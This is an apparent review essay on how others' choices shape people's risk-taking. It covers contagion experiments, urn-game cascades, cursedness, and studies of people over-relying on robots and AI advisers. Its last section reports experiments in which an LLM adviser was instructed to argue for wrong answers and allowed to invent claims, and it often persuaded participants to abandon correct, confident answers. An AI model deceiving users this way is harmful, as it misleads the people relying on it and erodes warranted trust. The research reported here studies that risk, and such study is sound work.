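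Participants moved towards both people. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.99 for the cautious person and 0.69 for the risk-seeking one. Here d is the average shift divided by how much the shift varied between participants, so it measures how consistent the effect was rather than how many extra gambles participants took. If the shifts followed a normal distribution, about 84% of participants moved towards the cautious person and about 75% towards the risk-seeking one.

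The pull towards caution was stronger overall than the pull towards risk, but the difference depended on how the experiment described the sure option. The difference was clear when participants could "lose" part of their initial money for certain (d = 0.63) and absent when they could "keep" part of it (d = 0.08), although the amounts were the same. However, participants in the "keep" version began closer to the cautious person, so they had less room to move in that direction. When Pan and colleagues divided each shift by the distance available, the pull towards caution was stronger in both versions. The same asymmetry appeared in the preregistered replication with 61 new participants.

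Participants who started further from the cautious person moved further towards that person, by about 0.45 units of $\alpha$ for each extra unit of distance. For the risk-seeker, the figure was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replication gave 0.43 and 0.12. Noise in the first measurement probably inflates all these figures, because the starting value is used to calculate both the distance and the shift, but that doesn't easily explain why the figures for the cautious person and the risk-seeker differ so much. Risk-seekers seem to shift people's tastes modestly, and people whose tastes are very different from theirs don't seem to shift more.

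Pan and colleagues also tested other explanations. Participants were not simply drifting towards risk neutrality, and those who predicted the other person's choices more accurately did not shift more. In the replication, participants correctly identified which kind of block they had just completed 99.4% of the time, so they were not confusing their own choices with their predictions.

### When part of the odds is hidden

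Pan and colleagues' second experiment, with 56 participants, covered part of the pie chart with a grey mask. Economists call this ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. The model adds a term for how people fill in what they can't see:

$$U = \left(p + \beta \cdot \frac{A}{2}\right) r^{\alpha}$$

where $A$ is the share of the chart under the mask and $\beta$ is positive for people who imagine that the hidden part favours them. The true chance in every ambiguous gamble was 50%. With half the chart covered, the ambiguity-seeking person whom participants observed ($\beta$ = 0.83) chose as if the chance of winning were 71%, and the ambiguity-averse person ($\beta$ = −0.83) as if it were 29%.

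Participants again moved towards the people they watched, but this time they showed no clear preference for the cautious one. Each extra unit of distance was associated with 0.52 units of movement towards the ambiguity-seeker and 0.49 towards the ambiguity-averse person. A replication with 62 participants also found no reliable asymmetry. But the evidence that the two effects are equal is weak. When Pan and colleagues pooled the original data and the replication, the results were about as likely with a small asymmetry as without one.

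A pure contagion account does not easily explain why bold choices had relatively more influence when the odds were partly hidden, which is also when an observer might reasonably wonder whether the other person had seen something. Pan and colleagues suggest that hidden odds may compel people to look for information in others' behaviour, though they also suggest a general urge to explore the unknown. Overall, however, participants moved a larger share of the way toward others' choices when the odds were known, and one would expect the opposite if they were treating those choices as information. They had also heard that the people they observed knew nothing extra.

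### Whether caution always spreads more easily

*Learning from Observing Others* found the opposite asymmetry. Watching a risk-seeker significantly increased people's preference for risky rewards, but watching a risk-avoider did not significantly reduce it, possibly because participants were already cautious and had little room to become more so. Pan and colleagues' correction for distance addresses this problem. The two studies also differ in timing, since Pan and colleagues measured choices made between bouts of observation. UC San Diego, describing its researchers' work on gambles with lives or money, also reports that peers can push people toward or away from risk.

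Risk-taking can even spread from computer-generated characters. Science of Intelligence's *Are we taking riskier decisions in the presence of others?* describes an experiment in which people inflated virtual balloons that could burst. Participants took the most risk when they could see three characters rather than five. If they had counted each character's behaviour as separate evidence about the balloons, five should have swayed them more than three. The result doesn't fit a simple form of contagion either, because more risk-takers would then have had more influence.

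### Choosing a lottery or merely being given one

People may also copy others because they care about how their winnings compare. If two people hold the same lottery and a single draw decides both payoffs, they win or lose together, so anyone who hates falling behind has a reason to copy. But Bault, Coricelli and Rustichini (2008), in *Interdependent Utilities*, found that social gains (earning more than a peer) had a stronger effect than social losses (earning less) on people's emotional ratings and bodily responses. That should weaken the motive to copy, because nobody can get ahead of a peer by holding the same lottery.

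Lahno and Serra-Garcia (2015), in *Peer effects in risk taking*, separated this concern from the influence of the peer's choice itself. Their participants, at the University of Munich, first chose alone between two lotteries at a time, such as a 50% chance of 20 euros and a certain 10 euros. They then made the same choices in pairs, with one draw deciding both people's payoffs. The second person in each pair said what they would choose for each lottery the first might hold. In one condition the first person chose that lottery, and in another a random process assigned it. In a control condition the first person only rolled a virtual die unrelated to the lotteries.

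| What the first person did | Second person departed from their earlier choice | Second person imitated the first |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled an irrelevant die | 17% | 3.6% |
| Received a lottery at random | 18% | 8.9% |
| Chose a lottery | 33% | 19.6% |

(Imitation has no real meaning in the die condition, so 3.6% is a baseline for changes of mind that happened to look like imitation.)

An assigned lottery doesn't reveal what its holder thinks, but it creates the same payoffs as a chosen one, so worries about falling behind should have the same effect in both conditions. Imitation roughly doubled when the first person chose, which suggests that the choice itself matters. The evidence is only moderately strong. Each of these two conditions had 60 people, half of them second movers, and the p-values were 0.07 for departures and 0.06 for imitation.

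Participants imitated the safer lottery more than the riskier one. When the peer chose a lottery, the imitation rates were 24% for the safer one and 19% for the riskier one. When the peer received a lottery at random, they were 12% and 8%. The peer's having chosen therefore increased imitation by about the same amount for both lotteries. Lahno and Serra-Garcia take this to mean that people follow a norm of conforming to others. They also rule out ordinary social learning, because everyone had complete information about the lotteries.

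But complete information about the odds doesn't settle which lottery is the better choice. An observer who finds the decision difficult may think the peer has considered it more carefully, which is still a belief about the peer, though about their judgement rather than hidden knowledge. Lahno and Serra-Garcia allow for something similar when they cite the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea that people without an objective standard use others' choices to judge whether their own are correct. Seon and colleagues likewise can't rule out that their participants wrongly credited a partner with special insight into the gambles. So these experiments exclude the belief that others have better information about the odds, but not all beliefs about what others know.

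### Lucky winners and visible outcomes

Copying is harder to interpret when observers can see how a gamble turned out. If an agent in the box game opens a box and finds 4 tokens, an observer who can pick the same box should do so, whether the agent knew where the tokens were or guessed. Seeing the outcome therefore gives people another reason to copy, one that involves neither contagion nor an inference about knowledge.

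Gutoreva and Ludvig studied this kind of learning in isolation. One participant sampled two doors 40 times and saw what each paid, while another watched. One door paid a fixed amount and the other was a gamble with the same average payoff. Both participants then chose a door privately, so the observer never saw the sampler's final choice and could not copy it. The 80 participants analyzed in the first experiment picked the risky door 46.6% of the time after watching and 40.3% of the time after sampling for themselves, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Evidently, people can learn from a stranger's wins and losses much as they do from their own.

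This is sensible if the outcomes reveal something about the observer's own options, as they did here, but it goes wrong if the winner was merely lucky. Suppose 80 people each take the 3 safe tokens while another 80 each bet blind on a separate set of 80 boxes. The gamblers average 0.05 tokens, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds 4 tokens and becomes the top earner. Anyone who copies the top earner's gamble on a fresh set of boxes can expect 0.05 tokens. High earners in games of chance tend to have taken large risks, and their luck is unlikely to repeat, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

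*When imitating successful others fails* reports three experiments on this mistake. In the first, with 96 participants, people imitated someone who had succeeded by accident, took more risks and did worse. In the second, with 208, people disproportionately chose to examine and then imitate the most successful examples rather than the least successful. The third, with 381, found the same pattern when participants could look at any example or none, and under different incentives.

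These results show that people will copy risks that harm them, but not why they do so. Participants may have taken success as a sign of skill or knowledge, or they may have thought the risky strategy was good no matter who used it. The box studies and Pan and colleagues' experiments avoid this ambiguity by hiding outcomes.

### Why modest contagion cannot easily produce extreme risks

Contagion is a plausible explanation of small shifts in gambles with known odds, where a slight change of taste can tip a close decision. Extreme risks need a far larger change. In the box game, where the safe option pays 3 tokens and the gamble pays 4 with probability $1/n$, a person guessing blind should gamble only if

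$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot 4^{\alpha} \ge 3^{\alpha}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \alpha \ge \frac{\ln n}{\ln (4/3)}$$

The table gives this threshold and the bonus $\psi$ that would make a risk-neutral observer copy the agent's box without believing that the agent knows anything.

| Boxes | Risk tolerance ($\alpha$) needed | Bonus needed, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.60 |
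| 80 | 15.2 | 2.95 |

Pan and colleagues' risk-seeking person, with an $\alpha$ of 1.87, would turn down even the 2-box gamble. An observer who fully adopted that person's tastes would therefore still play safe throughout the game, apart from occasional slips. An agent who takes the 80-box gamble blind must have much more extreme tastes, so the observer could in principle move further. But a risk-neutral observer who moved halfway to an $\alpha$ of 15.2 would reach only 8.1, just enough to take the 10-box gamble. Pan and colleagues' results give little reason to expect even that large a shift, since people who were further from the risk-seeker did not move noticeably more. The power utility model may also describe choices about such extreme gambles poorly, so these figures are only rough estimates.

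This argument doesn't depend on caution being more contagious than boldness, a claim that *Learning from Observing Others* casts doubt on. If caution does spread more easily, contagion is an even less likely source of extreme risks.

The bonus model is a more serious rival to the inference view. Unlike a general taste for risk, the bonus applies only to the agent's box, so it fits the results of both box studies. Participants mostly chose that box when they gambled, and they stopped gambling when the agent did. But the bonus would have to be worth almost three times as much with 80 boxes as with two. If a fixed bonus were just large enough to justify the 2-box gamble, the 80-box gamble would still look terrible.

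A defender of the bonus model could reply that the bonus grows as the gamble gets worse, but a simple wish to conform gives no obvious reason for it to grow. The inference view does give a reason, since a worse gamble is stronger evidence that the person taking it knows something.

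## The view that people learn too little from other people's choices

A gamble that looks terrible is evidence of hidden knowledge only to an observer who connects what people do with what they know. Many economists think that people learn less from others' choices than those choices reveal, an error called under-inference. If this error is common, people will often fail to follow an informed risk-taker even when the signal is clear.

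To show that an observer learned too little, researchers must know how much there was to learn. Economists therefore study the question with games in which they control what each player knows.

### The urn experiment

The standard game uses two urns, for example one with two red balls and one green ball, and another with two green and one red. The experimenter picks an urn at random and doesn't tell the players which it is. Players then take turns drawing a ball from it, looking at the ball privately, putting it back and guessing which urn it came from. Later players see the earlier guesses but not the earlier balls. A correct guess earns money.

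The first player should guess the colour of their own ball, which is right two-thirds of the time. The second player can work out the first player's ball from the guess. If the second player's own ball is the other colour, the evidence is balanced, so they may as well guess the colour of their own ball. Suppose both players guess red and the third draws green. Each red guess doubles the odds on the red urn and the green ball halves them, so the odds are 2 to 1 for red. The third player should therefore guess red, which starts an information cascade in which every later player should also guess red, whatever they draw.

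Mistakes by earlier players weaken the case for following them. If the first two players go against their own ball 10% of the time, each red guess multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, and the third player's odds drop to about 1.5 to 1. That error rate is realistic. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021) gives the same figure for participants in Anderson and Holt's (1997) experiment who had only their own ball to go on.

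Anderson and Holt ran the first experiment to document cascades. Cascades usually formed when the early guesses agreed strongly enough to make following them the better choice, and Anderson and Holt concluded that the theory fitted their data very well. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own experiment and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' guesses much better than Bayes' rule did. The two rules lead to the same guess whenever a player's ball matches the earlier guesses, so telling them apart requires cases in which the ball and the guesses conflict.

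### How much evidence it takes to overrule one's own ball

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments to study these conflicts. The average player went against their own ball only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded 2 to 1. Someone trying to guess correctly as often as possible would go against it at any odds above 1 to 1. In the example above, the odds that the third player's ball is misleading are exactly 2 to 1 if the earlier players never make mistakes, and lower if they do, so the average player would probably stick with green.

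Most participants did not follow others in situations where following was the better choice. According to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, they earned 53% of what was possible in these situations, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker worked out which choice was better. For each combination of a ball and a sequence of earlier guesses, Weizsäcker counted how often the ball had been misleading in the data. With few observations, this count depends heavily on luck. They report that in four of the experimental treatments, the method implied that the first player would have done better to go against their own ball, which can never be true. Players knew the real odds from the instructions, so they had no reason to respond to such flukes.

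Ziegelmeyer and colleagues showed that Weizsäcker's method could find a bias where there was none. They simulated players who understood the game and each other perfectly but chose with some random error. Such players go against their own ball more than half the time as soon as the chance that it is misleading exceeds 50%, but the method made them appear to wait until the chance reached 56% or 66%, depending on how error-prone they were.

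Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true odds, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. Most of the data were the same as Weizsäcker's.

| | Weizsäcker's estimate | With the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misleading ball at which half of players overrule it | 68% | 61% |
| Players follow others when they should | 44% | 60% |

The bias is smaller but still there, since players followed their own ball 92% of the time when that was the better choice. It was also fairly cheap. Participants earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, against 93% when they should have followed their own ball. (Weizsäcker's 53% seems to use a harsher yardstick, on which even the best choices would fall short of 100%.)

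Weizsäcker's web appendix gives some support to the criticism. For situations that occurred more than 10 times in the data, its simplest regressions imply that half of players overrule their ball when the chance that it is misleading is about 75%. For situations that occurred more than 100 times, where luck matters less, the figure is about 66%. This drop is what one would expect if noise had exaggerated the bias, though the situations may also differ in other ways. Even in the larger samples, tests in the appendix reject the hypothesis that players respond correctly to the odds.

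According to FORRT's database of replications, the published reply to *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* confirmed the bias but found it significantly smaller. The bias may shrink further with practice. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that it nearly vanished in a single experiment they ran, with almost 20,000 decisions.

### Seeing a ball or seeing someone's guess

Participants in urn games may rely too heavily on the ball they drew, or they may learn too little from others' guesses. These errors are hard to separate in the games because participants weigh both kinds of evidence at once. Foroughifar separated them by giving people one kind of evidence at a time.

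The experiment had 151 participants at the University of Toronto. In each round, a coin flip selected one of two boxes, each containing ten balls in a known mixture of black and white. For 21 rounds, participants saw a ball from the selected box and guessed which box it was. For another 21, they saw the guess of a "neighbour", an earlier participant who had seen a ball from the box. A neighbour who guesses according to the ball's colour passes on everything the ball reveals, so participants should have copied the guess.

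Participants went against the ball 4.9% of the time and against the neighbour 11.2% of the time. The second figure combines four versions of the experiment. When participants saw only the neighbour's guess, they went against it 14.5% of the time. Adding the neighbour's age, sex and education made almost no difference overall (14.1%), although participants were more likely to follow neighbours who had taken a course in probability or statistics. The rate fell to 9.4% when the neighbour was replaced by a computer program whose rule participants knew. When participants could see the neighbour's ball as well as the guess, they did not make statistically significantly more errors than when they saw a ball on their own.

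Participants also estimated the chance that each of their own guesses was right, so Foroughifar could check whether they had drawn the wrong conclusion or had failed to act on the right one. They guessed against their stated belief 1.8% of the time, both after seeing a neighbour's guess and after seeing a ball. But they considered the wrong box more likely in 9.5% of cases after seeing a neighbour's guess, compared with 3.1% after seeing a ball. The extra errors therefore came from misinterpreting the neighbour's guess.

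Foroughifar attributes these errors to uncertainty about how neighbours decide. This explains why participants would be less confident after seeing a guess, but not why they would choose the other box. Copying is the better choice as long as the neighbour follows the ball more often than not, and a participant would need a very low opinion of the neighbour to doubt that. Some people may have been inattentive, and some said they mistrusted the computer program. The errors were also concentrated in a minority of participants. While 54% never went against the information from their neighbour, 35% did so more than once.

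Overall, people followed a stranger's guess almost nine times in ten when they had no evidence of their own. This is much better than their record in the urn games, and their situation was closer to that of the party guest, who knows only public information about the company.

### When imitation helps

*Learning Through Imitation* let people watch one another repeatedly, whereas *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* tested single guesses. Its 606 participants played ten games of 20 rounds each, trying to work out whether six of the ten balls in an urn were red or six were green. In every round they guessed and then saw a new draw. The treatments varied what else they could see. The table gives the success rate that perfect reasoners in groups of eight could expect by the last round.

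| What participants saw besides their own draws | Perfect reasoners correct in round 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| Others' guesses | 90% |
| Others' draws | Over 99% |
| Others' draws and guesses | Over 99% |

Participants who saw others' guesses but not their draws clearly learned from the guesses. They were right more often than participants who saw only their own draws, by about 5 percentage points in the early rounds and almost 10 in the later ones. By round 13, they were already right more often than the other group was in round 20. They did worse than participants who could see everyone's draws, but this doesn't show that they inferred too little from the guesses. Perfect reasoners would also do worse, because a guess reveals only which way someone leans.

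Seeing others' guesses also helped participants who could already see everyone's draws, by about 5 percentage points, although a perfect reasoner would have ignored the guesses and counted the balls. Counting is error-prone, especially when the totals are close, and others' guesses helped correct mistakes. In close cases, participants chose the majority colour 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they could not. When one colour was well ahead, they almost entirely ignored others' guesses.

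People who relied more on others also did better. Among participants with low scores on a short intelligence test, those who responded most to others when the totals were close were right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. Among those with high scores, the figures were 91% and 81%. This comparison is correlational, so people who relied more on others may also have differed in other ways.

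*Learning Through Imitation* reproduces the main results with a model in which each person responds only to a rough tally of the draws and the last guess of one randomly chosen group member. Nobody in the model thinks about what that member knows. Good results from copying therefore don't show that people inferred what others knew.

Under-inference is common in these games, but people can also learn too much from others. *Learning Through Imitation* describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants moved four at a time. They would have done much better by relying only on their own information, because they misread what earlier players' choices revealed.

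### When a choice may reflect taste

Everyone in an urn game wants to guess correctly, but choices outside the laboratory also depend on taste. A neighbour who buys a new model of car may know that it is reliable or may just like how it looks. An observer will learn too little from the purchase if they overestimate the role of taste, and too much if they underestimate it.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023), in *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, tested this in two online experiments with 455 participants. They used gift cards for seven American businesses, including Starbucks, PetSmart and Home Depot. A card was worth either $20 or $100, with equal probability. Participants received a hint about its value that was right three times in four, then chose between the card and a cash bonus of $30, $40 or $50. Later they saw other people's choices, judged which hint each person had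 received, and said what they would choose in that person's place.

About half of participants took the card after a good hint, and almost nobody took it after a bad one. Taking the card was therefore nearly conclusive evidence of a good hint, but refusing it was much weaker evidence of a bad one, because many people refused even after a good hint. With these rates, Bayes' rule implies a one-in-three chance that someone who refused had a good hint.

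Observers' beliefs moved in the right direction in both cases, but by the wrong amount. They learned too little from seeing someone take the card, which was the revealing choice, and were not confident enough that this person had received a good hint. They also read too much into refusals, which were ambiguous, and were too confident that people who refused had received a bad hint. These errors affected observers' own choices less than their beliefs. After seeing someone take the card, they mostly chose as they would have if they had seen the hint themselves.

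Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong think that observers exaggerated how far others shared their tastes. Participants who would have taken a card after a good hint drew stronger conclusions from other people's choices about it. This bias explains the overconfidence about refusals well, since someone who likes Starbucks may find it hard to imagine refusing a Starbucks card without bad news. The same bias explains less clearly why people underestimated how much taking a card reveals. Hardly anyone would have taken a card after a bad hint, so observers who projected their own tastes should not have expected others to do so.

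The second experiment also told observers how much the person they were watching liked the business. Observers used this information sensibly, drawing weaker conclusions when someone who loved the business took its card. But they still made the main errors, and their inferences were, if anything, slightly worse overall.

### Cursedness

Economists often explain under-inference by cursedness, the failure to connect what other people do with what those people know. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the highest bidder is probably the one who overestimated it most. A cursed bidder overlooks what the lower bids reveal and pays too much.

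Ostrizek and Sartori (2021), in *Acquisition, (Mis)use and Dissemination of Information*, trace the formal model to Eyster and Rabin (2005). It covers a range from rational people to fully cursed ones, who treat others' actions as unrelated to their private information. A fully cursed observer knows how often people gamble overall but expects informed and uninformed people to gamble equally often. Someone partly cursed is in between. For an observer judging whether an agent has hidden knowledge, the model reduces to a simple average:

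$$q_{\text{cursed}} = (1-\chi)\,q + \chi\,\pi$$

Here $q$ is the probability from Bayes' rule, $\pi$ is the observer's probability before seeing the choice, and $\chi$ is the degree of cursedness, from 0 to 1. In the 80-box example, an observer who starts out 50% sure that the agent is informed should end up 93% sure, and copying is the better choice above about 75%. With a $\chi$ of 0.5, the observer is only 71% sure and plays safe. Any $\chi$ above about 0.42 prevents copying, so even moderate cursedness could make people ignore a risky choice that they ought to copy.

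Cursedness fits only some of the evidence. It predicts that observers will draw weak conclusions from every choice. They did so when someone took a gift card, but they drew conclusions that were too strong when someone refused one. It also doesn't explain why Foroughifar's participants sometimes went against their neighbour. Unless they were fully cursed, they should still have leaned towards the neighbour's box, only with less confidence.

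A little cursedness may even help a group. In Ostrizek and Sartori's model, cursed people gather and use more information of their own, so others can learn more from their actions. At low levels of cursedness, this benefit outweighs the harm from each person's mistakes.

### Whether an extreme risk is easier to read

A defender of the inference view can object that most of these tasks involve mild choices. In an urn game, guessing red costs no more than guessing green, so a guess reveals only a slight lean toward one colour. But taking an 80-box gamble without knowledge means giving up 98% of the safe payment on average, and very few people would want to do that. People who overlook what a guess about an urn reveals might still recognise the meaning of an extreme risk.

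Some results support the idea that clearer choices are easier to read. Foroughifar's participants made fewer errors when the mixtures in the boxes made the neighbour's ball more informative. However, some still went against the neighbour when one box was all white and the other all black, so that anyone who had seen a ball knew the answer. In the urn data, Weizsäcker's web appendix shows that later players learned relatively fast when all the earlier guesses agreed. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues argue that players did better after unanimous guesses because following them was worth more, not because they were easier to interpret.

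The gift-card experiments bear more directly on the question because the cost of the choice varied. Observers became more confident that someone had received a good hint when that person had given up a larger bonus to take the card, which is the reasoning the inference view requires. But the same observers inferred too little from the most revealing choices, which suggests that people could learn more from a more extreme risk but still less than they should.

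None of these gift-card choices was extreme, though. After a bad hint, a card was still worth $40 on average at face value. Someone who took it over $50 in cash gave up only a fifth of the cash on average, and someone who took it over $30 gained on average. Observers could reasonably have imagined people taking the card despite a bad hint, even though almost nobody did. An uninformed person choosing the 80-box gamble would be much harder to imagine.

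The box studies did use extreme risks, but participants' average ratings of the agents' knowledge were equivalent to a probability of only roughly 55% to 63%. These ratings look like under-inference, but the studies have no benchmark to confirm it. Participants did not learn how common informed agents were, and their doubts would have been reasonable if they thought many agents were reckless.

Cursedness could also produce such low ratings, but a rough comparison suggests that a belief in reckless gamblers fits the data better. If Bayes' rule implied near certainty and participants began with an even prior, they would need a $\chi$ of roughly 0.75 to 0.9 to give ratings that low. People that cursed would also have learned little when the agent in the second study switched to the safe bet, so their ratings should have stayed at about 37% to 45%. The actual ratings were lower, equivalent to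 about 23% and 33%. A belief in reckless gamblers allows for this larger drop because it gives people reason to doubt only risky choices.

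## The view that people defer to machines even when the machines are wrong

Foroughifar's participants followed a computer program more readily than they followed a neighbour, perhaps partly because they knew the program's rule. Many researchers argue that people often follow a machine without good reason to think it knows more than they do, and keep following it when it is wrong.

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output or guidance when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how experiments measure overreliance. Someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Most of the evidence below concerns reliance, so it shows that people follow wrong machines more clearly than it shows why.

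### From the cockpit to a staged fire

Early research on overreliance studied pilots and people who monitor automatic systems, and called the problem automation bias. A pilot who shuts down an engine because a warning system reports a fire, although every other instrument looks normal, has made a commission error, which means accepting a recommendation despite evidence against it. A related idea, complacency, is that people check an aid less as they come to trust it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy, so overreliance depended partly on motivation.

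In the best-known demonstration, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire, even though it had earlier guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the set-up. The robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, led volunteers to a conference room, in some cases entering the wrong room first and circling twice. While they were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had used to enter.

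Only 13 of them had seen the robot guide badly. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it.

Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake, because it was pointing to an exit and the way back was full of smoke. Georgia Tech notes that people in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, so a useful evacuation robot might well send them somewhere unfamiliar. The main experiment therefore shows that people overlooked the robot's earlier errors, but not that they would follow it into danger.

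The small follow-up studies come closer to showing that. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 participants across all the studies followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the main experiment followed it, about 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have too. That is a high rate for a robot that had visibly failed, but 16 people spread over several versions are too few to give a reliable estimate for any one version.

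Participants may also have felt safe, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists these among the researchers' possible explanations. The last explanation is quite plausible, because the experimenters had begun by asking participants to follow the robot.

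*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), by some of the same researchers, reports a very different result. Online participants had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. Self-reported trust was 53% lower when the robot performed poorly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use the robot again. This looks more like algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a machine after seeing it err, than overreliance.

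Two features of the maze may explain the difference. Participants had to decide whether they wanted the robot, so refusing it was normal. The robot's failures were also easy to recognise, because Robinette and colleagues had tested other kinds of failure and dropped those that participants took too long to notice. In one discarded version, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

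### Finding out that the machine was wrong

Whether people can see the machine's errors also matters with current AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, about what random guessing would give.

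Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was normally an LLM that was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, none or (in some experiments) half of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant.

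In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, an assistant that had been right on the first four questions persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong on all four persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task but never learned the correct answers. The two assistants persuaded 90% and 89%, so the second assistant's four wrong answers made almost no difference.

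Unsure people are easy to persuade, so the third experiment used a harder test. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. They assigned the 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. These are the results for those who had conversations:

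| Assistant's record over the first four questions | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded nearly half of participants to give up a correct answer they had felt sure of. The 10-point difference between the two assistants in that column is not statistically significant. With feedback, 21% switched, which was not reliably above the roughly 3% expected by chance.

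Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and then lose trust rather than gain it. The table only partly supports this. Feedback made people less likely to follow the bad assistant but more likely to follow the good one (from 38% to 67%). Participants who had just seen the assistant proved right four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question.

It's also not obvious that the participants without feedback were being foolish. Both assistants agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, and the participant felt confident about all four. The only clue to which assistant was bad was the quality of its arguments.

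Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone whose confident answers are right 55% of the time should generally defer to any adviser who is right more often. Participants didn't know their confidence was so unreliable, and deferring on this particular question was always a mistake, but a general willingness to be corrected would have helped many of them.

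Participants picked up some of the available clues. In the first four questions of the third experiment, when an assistant disagreed with people in conversations without feedback, it won them over 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. People resisted many of the false arguments, but this didn't make them more sceptical of the assistant later.

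People sometimes followed advice from an assistant they distrusted. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61% of them had just followed its advice.

### When "I don't know" is an option

Participants in those experiments had to pick one of two answers. Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer, which is often sensible when the question is about something they never noticed. Their five studies had 3,132 participants in total and used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that an LLM trained mostly on online text would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

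In the first study, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of asking the AI. Those answering alone declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a replication with 310 people used wrong answers the model had produced earlier. In the replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The next three studies added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants read the payment rule once and also rated their confidence. Study 3 repeated the rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings. Study 4 was like Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

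| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study, and it made people more confident. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average without the AI and 76 with it, although they answered correctly about a third as often when they had it.

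When money was at stake, people who could consult the AI asked for advice on fewer questions (4.9 of the six rather than 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 rather than 5.3 in Study 3) and gave more correct answers. But they still declined far less often than people without the AI.

The payment rule lets us estimate how much money this cost participants. They did better to decline a question unless they were more than 50% sure of the answer. Based on the figures in the table, paid participants without the AI would have lost about 3 to 8 cents over the six questions, and those with it about 36 to 39 cents. These sums are small, but the basic payment for taking part was only 30 pence.

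The drop in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation, even though the AI was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI's errors rule this out, but participants had no way of knowing how often it was wrong. They may have been used to better assistants. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone who expects an AI to be right about films has good reason to give its answer rather than say "I don't know".

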